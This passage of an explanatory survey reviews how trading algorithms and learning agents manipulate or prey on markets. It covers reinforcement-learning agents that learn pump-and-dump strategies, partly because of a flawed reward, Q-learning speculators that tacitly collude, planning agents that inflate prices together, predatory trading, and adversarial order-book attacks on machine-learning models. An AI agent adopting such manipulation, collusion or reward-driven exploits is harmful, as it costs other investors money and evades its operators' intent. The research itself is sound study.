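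The Microsoft figure is also too high for the way the model uses it. Tsaknaki and her co-authors scaled a daily volatility of 2.6% to 0.39 of a day, the average length of a metaorder in an earlier study. This gives the volatility over a whole metaorder, but the simulation adds that much noise at each of the 21 steps, so the price varies about 4.6 times too much overall. The correct volatility per step would be about 0.0037, which is close to the intermediate level. However, the impact coefficients are proportional to the same volatility, so a full correction might change them too.

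### The agent's reward

The agent learned to buy a little in each of the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last one, when it has to close its position. That is a profitable pattern in this market, but it may owe more to the reward than to any discovery about price impact. The published reward for each step is

reward = S × v − κ × v²

where S is the price. Since v is positive for a purchase, the agent gets credit for the value of whatever it buys, as if somebody had paid it to take the shares. The cash from a real trade would be −S × v − κ × v². Within a single step, the published reward is highest at v = S / 2κ, which is always a purchase. When Tsaknaki and her co-authors reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first instead.

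Over a whole round trip, the published reward ranks a losing strategy above a profitable one. The two-speed strategy that earns 0.001 in cash gets a total reward of about −0.003. Buying in three large steps and selling in 18 small ones loses 0.003 in cash but gets a total reward of about 0.001. These totals ignore the discount factor of 0.99, which gives the agent a further reason to buy early because it reduces the later charge for selling more than the earlier credit for buying.

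An agent that keeps buying small amounts until it has to sell everything will carry out a pump-and-dump in this market even if it has learned nothing about concave impact. The best such strategy has an expected profit of 0.0005, the same as the agent earned at the two lower volatilities.

The size of the agent's trades is harder to explain. At a price of 1, the published reward for a single step is highest when the agent buys 1,667 units, far above the limit of 15. But the spread of its results implies that it bought only about 0.05 units a step. The program may have used a different formula from the published one, or training may have ended far from the reward's maximum. The experiment shows that a neural network can end up with a profitable manipulation, but it is much weaker evidence that the pursuit of profit led the network there.

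### Starting a trend

Mizuta's genetic algorithm is a clearer example because it selected strategies by their actual trading profit. Its market had 900 ordinary traders who each forecast the price from the recent trend, random noise, and the gap between the price and the share's fundamental value of 10,000. Mizuta drew each trader's weight on the trend from between 0 and 100, and the other two weights from between 0 and 1. Most were therefore strong feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

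The program's strategy was a list of 800 actions, one for every tenth order in the market. Each action was to buy one share at the best ask, sell one at the best bid, or do nothing, so the program could not place a false order. Mizuta began with 10,000 random lists and ran each one through the simulated market. Mizuta then kept the 400 most profitable lists unchanged and replaced most of the others with combinations of two of those 400, altering some actions at random. After 1,500 rounds, or 15 million simulated markets, Mizuta examined the best list.

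It bought heavily around the 2,000th order, which pushed the price above the fundamental value. By about the 3,000th order it had almost stopped buying, but the price kept rising because the feedback traders expected the trend to continue. Between roughly the 4,000th and 6,000th orders, it sold its shares to the feedback traders at higher prices than it had paid. This is closest to momentum ignition among the practices on the European list.

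Nobody gave the program the idea of starting a trend, and its reward was trading profit alone. But every simulation used the same random numbers, so the 900 traders behaved the same way in every run unless the program's own trades changed the price. In effect, the program could replay one day 15 million times and adjust its actions to that day. The result is a fixed script rather than a policy that responds to the state of the market, and Mizuta acknowledges that nobody can test it on new data.

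Mizuta aimed to show that a program can discover manipulation without its builder intending it, and argues that one example is enough. That is fair for a claim about possibility. A trading agent in a real market would have a much harder task, because it would get only one attempt at each day and would have to recognise when enough feedback traders were present. Several learning agents may also inflate a price together, so that none has to start the trend alone.

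### Losing on trades to gain on a benchmark

A trader who holds a contract whose value depends on the price can profit from manipulation even in a market where every round trip loses money. In the earlier example of marking the close, buying 2,000 shares was profitable because the trader's contract covered 10,000. Zhang (2019) notes that the contracts settled on a benchmark often cover a much larger volume than the trades that determine it.

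Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all trades over 10,000 time steps. The manipulator's total gain was

total gain = gain from trading + ψ × benchmark

where ψ, the size of its contract, was either 40 or −40. With 40, the manipulator wants a high benchmark, and with −40 it wants a low one.

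In this first version, the method of manipulation was built in. The manipulator started from the same kind of random price as the other traders, then shifted it by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that helped its contract. The asset was worth about 100,000. The ordinary traders could choose among five strategies. In all three kinds of market they tried, the researchers found an equilibrium in which the manipulator used a shift of 2,500. As in the grid model of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, the manipulator selected a profitable manipulation from a list, but it could also choose not to manipulate.

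*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators that learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulators earned less from trading than they would have by trading honestly, but their gains on the contract exceeded the shortfall. In the 2019 simulations, the ordinary traders gained as a group because the manipulator accepted worse prices when it traded with them. People outside the market who held the other side of the contract lost money. An exchange that looked only for traders harmed in its own market could therefore miss the damage.

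The researchers put the contract into the agent's reward, which gave it an incentive to move prices, so the agent only had to learn how. A bank could create the same incentive by accident if it trained an agent on the combined profit of a desk that holds both shares and derivatives. Leaving the derivatives out of the reward would remove the incentive, but the agent then couldn't manage the risk of the desk's whole position. Legal scholars have since used the benchmark experiments to argue for changes to manipulation law.

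### The Jane Street case

In an interim order of July 3, 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of a similar scheme on a far larger scale. SEBI alleged that the firm manipulated the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares on which investors trade large volumes of options. People at the firm allegedly chose and ran the strategies, and SEBI has not alleged that an algorithm discovered them.

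SEBI alleged that the firm bought the banks' shares and futures, which raised the index, while building up an options position that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures. By SEBI's account, the share trades cost the firm money, like the purchases in the benchmark experiment, and the profit came from the options. SEBI put the unlawful gains at about ₹48.4 billion ($503 million).

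SEBI barred Jane Street from trading in India but lifted the ban after the firm deposited the disputed amount in an escrow account. The firm denies manipulation and has appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), the firm had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026.

Jane Street's lawyer told the tribunal that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of the firm's trading, and that they rose when it sold. This is relevant but not decisive, because a price can rise while one firm sells if others buy more, and it might have risen further without the sales. As Pirrong pointed out, nobody can observe what the price would otherwise have been.

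The firm also told the tribunal that neither the National Stock Exchange nor SEBI itself had found evidence of manipulation in earlier investigations of its trading, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026).

The immediate dispute is over Jane Street's request for complete order logs with times, prices, quantities and the identities of the traders on the other side. These could help it estimate how much of each price move came from other people's orders. SEBI replies that it has already provided everything it relied on, and that the other traders' identities are irrelevant because it does not accuse them of colluding with the firm. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents. SEBI described the case as still under investigation, and the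 tribunal has yet to rule on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

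## Learning agents that push prices together

Mizuta's program started its trend alone. When several learning agents trade in the same market, each one's profit depends on what the others do, and they can settle into a joint strategy without exchanging messages, as long as the market price reflects how the others have been trading. In simulations, such agents have learned to compete less with each other and, in later work, to inflate a price together. It is much less certain that real firms' algorithms would do the same.

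### Two speculators who hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with two speculators, each run by its own Q-learning program. In every period they trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, whose value is 1 on average. Only the speculators know the value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, and "information-insensitive" investors buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above 1. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders.

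In the main version, each unit that the speculators buy raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 2 this period. Without noise, the paper's formulas give these results:

| | Units each speculator buys | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
| Cartel | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 |
| One speculator cheats on the cartel | 188 and 125 | 1.63 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

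When two speculators compete, each buys the amount that is best for itself and ignores that its purchases raise the price for the other. A cartel buys less and earns more, but either member could earn even more by cheating.

Dou and his co-authors place the programs' profits on a scale between these benchmarks:

collusion measure = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

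With very little noise, the measure averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulations. Even a perfect cartel in this market earns only 12.5% more than competing speculators, though, and the programs earned about 10% more. The extra money came mainly from the information-insensitive investors. Prices also became less accurate, because speculators who hold back move the price less towards the asset's value.

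### Punishment triggered by the price

In the example, a speculator who cheats on the cartel gains 7.8 once. If the other speculator responds by competing, the cheater loses 6.9 in each period of competition, so two periods are enough to make cheating unprofitable. The speculators can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price. If it has moved further than cautious trading would explain, someone has probably traded aggressively.

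The programs arrive at this arrangement without reasoning about each other. Their state consists of the last price, the last asset value and the current asset value. Early in training, both trade mostly at random, and aggressive trading looks best in every state. As they trade at random less often, both trade aggressively, prices react strongly to the asset's value, and the table entries for aggressive trading fall towards the competitive profit.

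When the last price reacted only moderately, trading aggressively leads back to the less profitable state, so the entry for aggressive trading falls until it is below the one for cautious trading. Once both programs trade cautiously after a moderate reaction, the next reaction is usually moderate too, and the pattern sustains itself. After a strong reaction, aggressive trading still has the highest entry, so the programs return to it. This punishes cheating, although neither program represents it as a punishment.

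To test this explanation, Dou and colleagues disturbed the trained programs with an unexpected noise order. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average trade had no effect on their next trades. Orders of 2.5% to 15% made both programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts regardless of the order's size. The response weakened a period later and then died out. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' state, the collusion measure dropped to zero. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the change removed only the programs' means of detecting aggressive trading.

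However, the mechanism dominated only in unusually quiet markets, where the standard deviation of noise trading was below about 2.7 units, while each speculator typically traded about 100. It also required many information-insensitive investors. When there are few, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so speculators have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and the price mostly reflects noise.

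### Learning to avoid aggressive trades

The programs also earned more than competitive profits in noisy markets, but for a different reason. Suppose noise trading has a standard deviation of 100 units, and noise traders buy 100 units while the speculators are also buying. The price rises by an extra 0.2, which costs a speculator 33 if it is buying 167 units and 25 if it is buying 125. Profits therefore vary more when a speculator trades aggressively.

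Q-learning corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If a run of good luck makes an action's table entry too high, the program keeps choosing the action and the entry comes back down. But if a run of bad luck makes the entry too low, the program stops choosing the action before further trials can correct it. Dou and his co-authors call this over-pruning. As a result, both speculators trade too cautiously, which raises their joint profits at the noise traders' expense.

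This arrangement includes no punishment for cheating. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade aggressively for a single period, it gained and the other lost, but neither changed its behaviour afterwards. The researchers call this arrangement "artificial stupidity" and the price-triggered version "artificial intelligence".

A better learner should be able to exploit the stupid version. The bias shrinks when the learning rate is lower, because each entry then averages over more experience. Dou and his co-authors reply that perhaps no speculator wants to start a race towards better algorithms. When they let the programs learn their own learning rates too, the programs sometimes settled on cruder ones. But trading firms employ people to look for this kind of improvement, who would not need Q-learning to find it.

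### Collusion or manipulation?

In the newspaper column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". Brown argues that collusion means having a secret agreement, yet the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and his co-authors instead define collusion by behaviour. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense.

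Both mechanisms meet that definition, but Brown's objection is much stronger against over-pruning, where the speculators are just bad at finding the competitive strategy. The price-triggered version has the essential parts of a cartel, including a way to detect cheating and a response that makes cheating unprofitable. Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, which this version still lacks.

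Neither version is manipulation in the usual sense. The speculators buy an asset worth more than its price, which moves the price towards its value. They would want to buy even more if their orders had no effect on the price, so the trades pass Perdue's test of economic purpose. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) makes the distinction less clear by treating collusion in financial markets as a sustained departure of prices from fundamental value. Manipulators can cause such a departure too, but they do it by pushing the price away from value, whereas these speculators don't push it close enough.

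### Inflating a price together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the second paper by the same three economists, does concern manipulation. It describes a market with informed speculators, feedback traders like those in Mizuta's market, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but can trade only limited amounts. The speculators can profit by buying together until the price is well above the asset's fundamental value, then selling to the feedback traders. They can also do the reverse, creating a "negative bubble".

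An example with invented numbers shows why this requires planning. Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and each share bought or sold moves the price by one cent. Everyone who trades in a period gets that period's final price. Feedback traders buy 0.65 shares for every cent the price rose in the previous period.

Two agents each buy 100 shares in the first period, which raises the price to $12.00. In the second period, the feedback traders buy 130 shares, and the price reaches $13.30 if the agents keep their shares. In the third, the feedback traders buy about 85 more while the agents sell all 200 of theirs, and the price falls to about $12.15.

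| When the agents sell | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the second period | −$70 | −$70 |
| Both in the third period | $14.50 | $14.50 |
| First in the second period, second in the third | $30 | −$50.50 |

The plan works only if both agents wait until the third period to sell. Selling then is profitable if the feedback traders buy more than about 0.62 shares for each cent of the previous price rise. If both agents sold in the second period, the feedback traders would have to buy more than one share for each cent to make the sale profitable. Arbitrageurs who sell the overpriced shares would raise both thresholds.

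The last row illustrates the first obstacle, which Dou calls time inconsistency. Once the price is high, each agent has a reason to abandon the plan and sell before the other. The second obstacle is that deviations are hard to punish if no large bubble forms. According to Dou, the trained agents overcame both obstacles with "compounded" price triggers, a more elaborate form of the rule in the first paper.

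Goldstein calls the programs in the first paper "reactive" because they only respond to past outcomes. Those in the second also have a planning component that helps them anticipate how events will develop. The difference is partly one of degree, because ordinary Q-learning also credits an action for the states it leads to. But a reactive program has to complete the whole sequence of buying, waiting and selling by chance, often enough to learn to credit the first purchase with the final profit. A program that can predict the later steps needs less trial and error to find the sequence.

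In Goldstein's illustration, the fundamental value rises, and the planning agents buy enough to push the price above it, then sell until the price returns to that value. Reactive agents behaved differently. Dou reports that the agents adopted such strategies when feedback trading was "strong", and Goldstein reports that prices became more volatile. Neither gives a figure, so it is hard to judge whether the feedback in the simulations was stronger than in real markets.

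The extra purchases fail Perdue's test, since they make sense only because feedback traders will respond. But an investigator would find them hard to spot, because the agents start by buying on real good news, as honest traders would. A price that overshoots is not evidence of coordination either. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put language-model agents into a simulated auction and found that the agents extrapolated from recent prices and reproduced patterns from classic experiments with human traders. Agents like these could also replace the feedback traders as victims.

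### From the simulation to the market

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms avoid a common problem with experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory. Algorithms "do not know the difference", so Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets. This goes further than the first paper, which presents its experiments as a qualitative proof of concept.

The argument shows only that the same program would learn in the same way in the same market. A Q-learning agent's policy depends on the market it trained in. In the first paper, more noise replaced one kind of collusion with another, and removing a single input eliminated the price-triggered kind. Applying the results to a real exchange requires knowing that its traders, noise and prices resemble the simulated ones.

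The length of the training is particularly unrealistic. Across the first paper's experiments, the programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable strategies. Each period ends when the asset's true value becomes known. If that happened once per trading day, as with options that expire daily, 20 million periods would take about 80,000 years. Collusion may emerge sooner, because the researchers waited until no strategy had changed for a million periods. A firm could also shorten the training by pooling experience from many assets, but hardly enough to make it practical.

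Firms could instead train their agents in a simulator. In conference slides that share the first paper's title, Yang (2025) asks whether traders really train offline for so long, and whether they have enough observations when market conditions keep changing. Offline training also creates a coordination problem. The simulated speculators adapted to each other during training, as did the market makers that learned to divide up spoofing. But a real firm would have to guess how its rivals behave and train against that guess, and two agents trained separately might not treat the same price as a trigger.

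The two speculators in the first paper also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and his co-authors think this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and suggest that real firms may become similar by building on the same models. That is plausible for small firms that buy their software, but less so for large ones that develop their own in secret. The paper's theory also predicts less collusion as more informed speculators enter the market.

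The victims are simpler than real investors. The information-insensitive investors follow a fixed rule, so they never learn that they are selling too cheaply, and the noise traders trade at random however much they lose. The market maker does adapt, by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods, and the researchers report that the results also hold when it uses Q-learning.

Some related findings suggest that learning programs compete less than they should. Yang cites a study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which Q-learning market makers failed to undercut each other's prices. That study also used simulations, but Dou and his co-authors cite research by Assad and others that links algorithms to higher prices in real product markets. Sellers in those markets can usually see each other's prices, so they can detect a rival's price cut more easily than a trader can infer another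 trader's orders from a noisy share price.

No comparable evidence exists for financial markets. Dou and his co-authors report that Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but they give no data for this. They also mention an SEC-approved Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, but an order type is a service that an exchange offers its customers, not a speculator trading on private information. Testing for collusion would require order records that identify which traders use learning algorithms, so researchers could check whether those traders trade less aggressively than others with similar information.

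## Predatory trading against predictable algorithms

The learning agents in Dou's simulated market profited from feedback traders because they could predict what those traders would buy. Algorithms that execute large orders can be predictable too. If a trader realises that a pension fund's algorithm will keep buying a share for the next hour, the trader can buy shares now and sell them to the algorithm later at a higher price. Predatory trading means profiting in this way from another trader's known or foreseeable need to buy or sell, at that trader's expense.

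A predator exploits trades the victim has to make anyway, so it does not need a spoofer's false signals. It also usually owes the victim no duty, unlike a front-running broker, who breaches a duty to a client by buying for itself before filling the client's order. Predation is harder to distinguish from supplying liquidity, since both can profit when a fund sells a large holding cheaply. The liquidity supplier buys while the fund is selling, which supports the price, whereas the predator sells alongside the fund, which pushes the price down further, and buys afterwards.

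### A forced sale

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, model a market with a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors. The long-term investors buy more only when the price falls, and they don't try to predict price swings. The price is

price = expected final value − λ × shares held by long-term investors

where λ is the price impact of one share. In the paper's example, the expected final value is 140, λ is 1 and there are 40 shares. Two hedge funds hold 8 shares each and the long-term investors hold 24, so the price is 116. Neither fund can hold more than 10. One fund then runs into financial trouble and has to sell everything, and the other knows it.

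1. Both funds sell their 8 shares at the same pace. The price falls to 100, and each fund gets an average of 108 a share.
2. The distressed fund has now finished. The predator buys 10 shares at an average of 105, and the price recovers to 110.

The table compares this with what would happen if the second fund waited until the forced sale was over and then bought two shares.

| | Second fund preys | Second fund waits |
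|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 100 | 108 |
| Final price | 110 | 110 |
| Distressed fund's revenue | 864 | 896 |
| Second fund's net cost of adding two shares | 186 | 218 |

The predator gains 32 and the distressed fund loses 32. The predator earns nothing from its own price impact, since it would break even if it sold 8 shares and bought them back with nobody else trading. Its profit comes from the price fall that the distressed fund causes, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this to distinguish predation from manipulation. The predator's sales also pass Perdue's test of economic purpose, because selling before an expected fall makes sense even for a trader too small to move the price.

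Competition among predators protects the victim, because each predator stops selling sooner to buy back before the others push the price up. When a third of the large traders are in distress, and the large traders' total holdings and capacity stay the same, the paper's formulas give a price overshoot of 3.3 points with two predators and 0.3 points with 18. If the healthy traders have enough unused capacity, they buy immediately instead of preying. Predation is therefore most dangerous in illiquid markets where few traders could absorb the sale.

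### When traders hold back

In *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan add temporary price impact to the model, so selling quickly is costly. The predator and the victim both rush to sell, and the predator later buys back. Because of this rush, the predator gains only 50% to 80% of what the victim loses, and the rest goes to the investors who trade with the two of them.

Dealers who meet repeatedly can avoid this waste by sparing each other. A dealer holds back as long as it expects future help to be worth more than the profit from preying once. That profit grows with the square of the forced sale's size, so cooperation tends to break down when the sale is unusually large. It also breaks down if one dealer is much less likely than the other to get into trouble. When trouble is rare, cooperation lasts only if the safer dealer needs help at least 50% to 80% as often as the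 other, depending on the market's price impact.

Carlin and his co-authors quote a newspaper report about Citigroup as an example of a breakdown. In August 2004 the bank sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes and bought some back more cheaply within an hour. Rivals complained that it had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market.

This restraint is unlikely to protect a pension fund's execution algorithm. In the model, dealers know who is trading and can punish predators, but most exchange trading is anonymous. High-frequency firms also try to end the day with little inventory, so they rarely need the same restraint from others.

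### How execution algorithms become predictable

The simplest execution algorithm, TWAP (time-weighted average price), splits a large order into equal pieces and trades them at regular intervals. An observer who has spotted a few pieces can guess when the next ones will arrive. Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, measured the regularity of these pieces in three ways and found that large orders with more regular patterns cost more to execute. The link weakened when anticipation became harder, for example after US regulators banned some traders' unfiltered access to exchanges. This suggests that anticipation explains part of the extra cost.

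Irregular pieces of a metaorder still leave a trace if they all go in the same direction. Suppose other traders' orders are equally likely to be purchases or sales. After 100 trades, the difference between the numbers of purchases and sales has a standard deviation of 10. If a metaorder to buy accounts for a fifth of the trades, its 20 purchases raise the expected difference to 20, or two standard deviations, which is enough to suspect a large buyer. *How efficiency shapes market impact* (2011) similarly estimates that others can detect a metaorder after about 20 steps. An algorithm that trades half as fast stays hidden for four times as many market trades. Real markets are less tidy because several metaorders often overlap.

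Some algorithms are predictable because of their task. Index funds usually trade on the day an index changes so that their returns match it, and index providers normally announce the changes in advance. Stop-loss orders sell automatically when a price falls to a set level, and traders can often guess where those levels are. Before the 1987 stock market crash, many institutions used "portfolio insurance", selling shares mechanically as prices fell. According to the official report that Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote, other institutions sold in anticipation of these sales, which triggered more mechanical selling.

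### Fast traders around large orders

The best evidence on secret orders comes from *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017). It combines the trades of four institutional investors in 30 Swedish shares from 2011 to early 2013 into 5,136 metaorders. The average metaorder was worth $2.2 million and took just over four hours. Exchange records at the time also identified ten large high-frequency firms.

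At first these firms mostly traded against the institutions, for instance by selling to a fund that was buying. If an order lasted more than about seven hours, they switched to trading in the same direction as the institution and built positions averaging around $300,000. They did not do this in comparable periods when none of the four institutions was trading. Only about 500 of the 3,151 buy orders and 200 of the 1,985 sell orders lasted long enough for the switch to show up clearly.

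This pattern does not fit the 2005 model well. In that model, the predator trades alongside the victim from the start, and the price later recovers. The Swedish firms joined late, and the price changes were mostly permanent because the orders they joined tended to reflect good information about the company. Economists call this "back-running", in which a fast trader works out that a well-informed investor is buying and takes part of the profit by buying too.

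When the firms traded one standard deviation more in the institution's direction, the order cost $4,480 more and the firms earned $850 more before expenses. The increase in cost was larger than the average order's cost of $4,294. But van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the firms caused the increase, and an order based on good information would probably become more expensive anyway as the information spread.

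*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) has better evidence on causes. In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging traders for every message they sent to an exchange, and high-frequency firms sent about 20% fewer. The price impact of large institutional orders then fell by about 15%, and by 28% for the investors with the best records. But the fixed part of the trading cost rose by about three basis points, probably because market makers widened their spreads to pay the fee. Orders above roughly $2 million became cheaper to trade, and smaller ones more expensive.

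Much of what looks like predation in these data was ordinary inventory management. A market maker who has just sold shares to a fund has to replace them, so it competes with the fund to buy more. Korajczyk and Murphy found that high-frequency firms reduced a typical position by 32.4% in 15 minutes during an institutional order, compared with 21.6% at other times. They attribute the difference, a third of the reduction during institutional orders, to what the firms inferred from the order.

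### Announced orders

The United States Oil Fund's predictable trading should have made it an easy target for predators. One trader told the Wall Street Journal that profiting from the fund was "like taking candy from a baby". The fund holds oil futures and must "roll" them every month, selling the expiring contracts and buying later ones. It publishes the dates, and anyone can estimate the amounts. It also tries to trade at the official closing price, which the exchange sets over two minutes, and its orders were often larger than the whole market's volume in those two minutes.

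Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, examined individual accounts' trades around twelve of these rolls in 2008 and 2009 and found little or no evidence of predation. Spreads were narrower on roll days, more orders waited near the best prices, and more accounts supplied liquidity. Many traders sold the expiring contract before the roll and bought it back while the fund was selling, absorbing some of its sales.

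The paper attributes this to price impact in oil futures being mostly temporary. In the expiring contract, it almost disappeared within a minute. A predator who sells alongside the fund needs the price to stay low long enough to buy back cheaply afterwards. If the price recovers at once, it is lowest while the fund is selling, so that is the time to buy. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model leaves out this kind of recovery.

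The fund still paid about 0.25% per roll, or 3% a year, because prices moved against it before each roll. Some of this money presumably went to the traders who had sold in advance. Whether they exploited the fund depends on what it would have paid without them, and the paper's theory implies that the fund would have paid more.

Other traders are also more willing to take the other side of an announced order, because they can infer that it isn't based on private information. This helps a fund that has to roll its contracts, but an investor with good news about a company would give away its advantage by announcing its order. The Swedish and Canadian institutions therefore had good reason not to announce theirs.

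### Learning agents and large orders

An agent that learns from profit might discover predation by itself. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) tested this in *When AI Trading Agents Compete* with a market maker trained by reinforcement learning. In their simulated order book, each order makes further orders more likely, so a metaorder moves the price without a built-in impact formula. A TWAP algorithm bought or sold about one share a second. The researchers told the market maker whether this algorithm was active and which way it was trading, so the agent did not have to detect it.

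They measured the agent's performance by its Sharpe ratio (average profit relative to the variability of that profit) and measured the TWAP algorithm's cost in basis points.

| | TWAP buying | TWAP selling |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's Sharpe ratio before TWAP starts | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| Agent's Sharpe ratio while TWAP trades | 150.4 | −5.0 |
| TWAP's cost without the agent | 7.05 | 10.36 |
| TWAP's cost with the agent | 0.24 | 2.31 |

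Jafree and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to exploit buy orders, but the evidence is weak. The agent tended to hold shares whenever the TWAP algorithm was active, with a median of six when the algorithm was buying and four when it was selling. Holding shares makes money when someone else is pushing the price up and loses money when someone is pushing it down, so the agent may have learned only to hold shares in both cases. After more training, both medians fell to two, and the researchers used the earlier version of the agent for their tests.

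The agent also did not harm its supposed victim, the TWAP algorithm, whose costs fell from 7.05 to 0.24 when the agent was present. The comparison is not quite fair, because the algorithm seems to have traded for only half as long in these tests and shorter orders have less impact, but that would not explain such a large drop. The agent was probably supplying liquidity.

Two agents that both have large orders to execute can also learn to compete over who trades first. In some runs in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), the agent that traded faster had consistently lower costs. In other runs the pair seemed to cooperate. The agents could learn about each other's strategies only through the price. The competition to trade first resembles the rush to sell in Carlin's model, but both agents had to trade anyway, so neither entered the market just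 to exploit the other.

Market makers also have a defensive reason to watch for large orders. In the simulations in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), other traders often filled a market maker's limit orders just before the price moved against it. Orders at the second-best prices were less exposed to this than those at the best. A learning market maker that detects a metaorder may therefore just move its offers to less exposed prices, which raises the fund's costs without any predatory trades.

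### Defences

A trader can vary the size and timing of its orders to avoid detection, but this makes it harder to keep price impact low. In Carlin's model, a seller whom nobody is watching should sell at a constant rate, which is the easiest pattern to detect. *Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur* (2008) studies this trade-off when an opponent must infer the seller's position from price movements. Keeping the position secret greatly reduces the seller's costs, but only if the seller accounts for what each trade reveals.

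Trading more slowly also helps hide an order, but the price may move before the order is filled. In the Swedish data, half of an institution's private information was reflected in the price after about three hours. The institutions nevertheless cut their share of trading volume by about half once high-frequency firms started trading in the same direction.

Many exchanges offer hidden orders, which do not appear in the order book. A predator can search for them by pinging (sending small test orders). According to *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (2019), this works especially well on exchanges that notify a trader of its own trades immediately but update everyone else at intervals, because the predator can act before others see the trade.

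Hiding only the exact size of an order may not protect it from "sandwich" attacks, in which an attacker buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it. *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026) analyses these attacks when the attacker knows only that the order's size lies within some range. The bottom of that range alone determines whether the attack is sure to cover its costs, so an order known to be at least $1 million is as exposed as one known to be exactly $1 million.

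Learning may also help the victims. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) trained an execution algorithm that earned more than standard strategies in simulated markets. Some traders in those markets reacted to volume imbalance, and one had a large order of its own, but none adapted to exploit the new algorithm. Jafree and colleagues suggest that an execution algorithm could pause or change its strategy when its costs rise unexpectedly. They haven't tested this, and a predator might learn to trigger the pauses.

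### Why most of this trading is lawful

Manipulation law mainly targets false signals and artificial prices, and other rules punish the misuse of confidential information. A firm that infers a pension fund's order from public data and trades on the inference does neither. Its purchases are much like those of any investor who expects a price to rise. Banning them would require a rule against trading on inferences from public data, which would also restrict market makers who use such inferences to protect themselves.

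The case for a ban is also weak because the overall harm is uncertain. Strehle (2016), in *Are Order Anticipation Strategies Harmful?*, has little doubt that anticipation raises institutions' costs but considers its wider effect an open question. Back-running can bring prices closer to an asset's value sooner, but Korajczyk and Murphy warn that investors may do less research if fast traders take part of the reward. Predation that makes a price overshoot is harder to defend, and it could count as manipulation under a test based only on effects such as price accuracy.

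Predatory trading stops being lawful when a trader misuses a client's confidential order or creates another trader's need to trade instead of predicting it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that selling can reduce another fund's wealth enough to force it to sell too. A trader who sells for that purpose is profiting from its own price impact, as in momentum ignition, and would fail Perdue's test. The European list of manipulative practices also includes pinging for hidden orders, and prosecutors have charged traders who used real orders to exploit another firm's pricing algorithm.

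## Altering the inputs of machine-learning trading models

Predatory traders profit from orders that another algorithm was going to send anyway. An attacker can also change the algorithm's decisions by altering the data it uses to forecast prices. Spoofing is a crude way to do this. A more precise method, from machine-learning research, is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to a model's input chosen to make the model err.

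The idea comes from image recognition. An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of thousands of pixel values. An attacker who knows the model can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, and then change every pixel slightly in that direction. A person notices no difference, but the model may no longer recognise a stop sign. Random changes of the same size do much less damage because their effects mostly cancel out.

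### From pixels to orders

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to order books. Markets are in one respect easier to attack than cameras, because an exchange sends every order directly to everyone who buys its data, whereas a sticker on a stop sign has to work from different angles and in different light.

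An attacker can't freely set the numbers in an order book. Placing orders adds volume but never removes anyone else's. Each order ties up money, may trade, and stays in the book, where it affects later snapshots. Orders also come in whole shares, so very fine adjustments are impossible.

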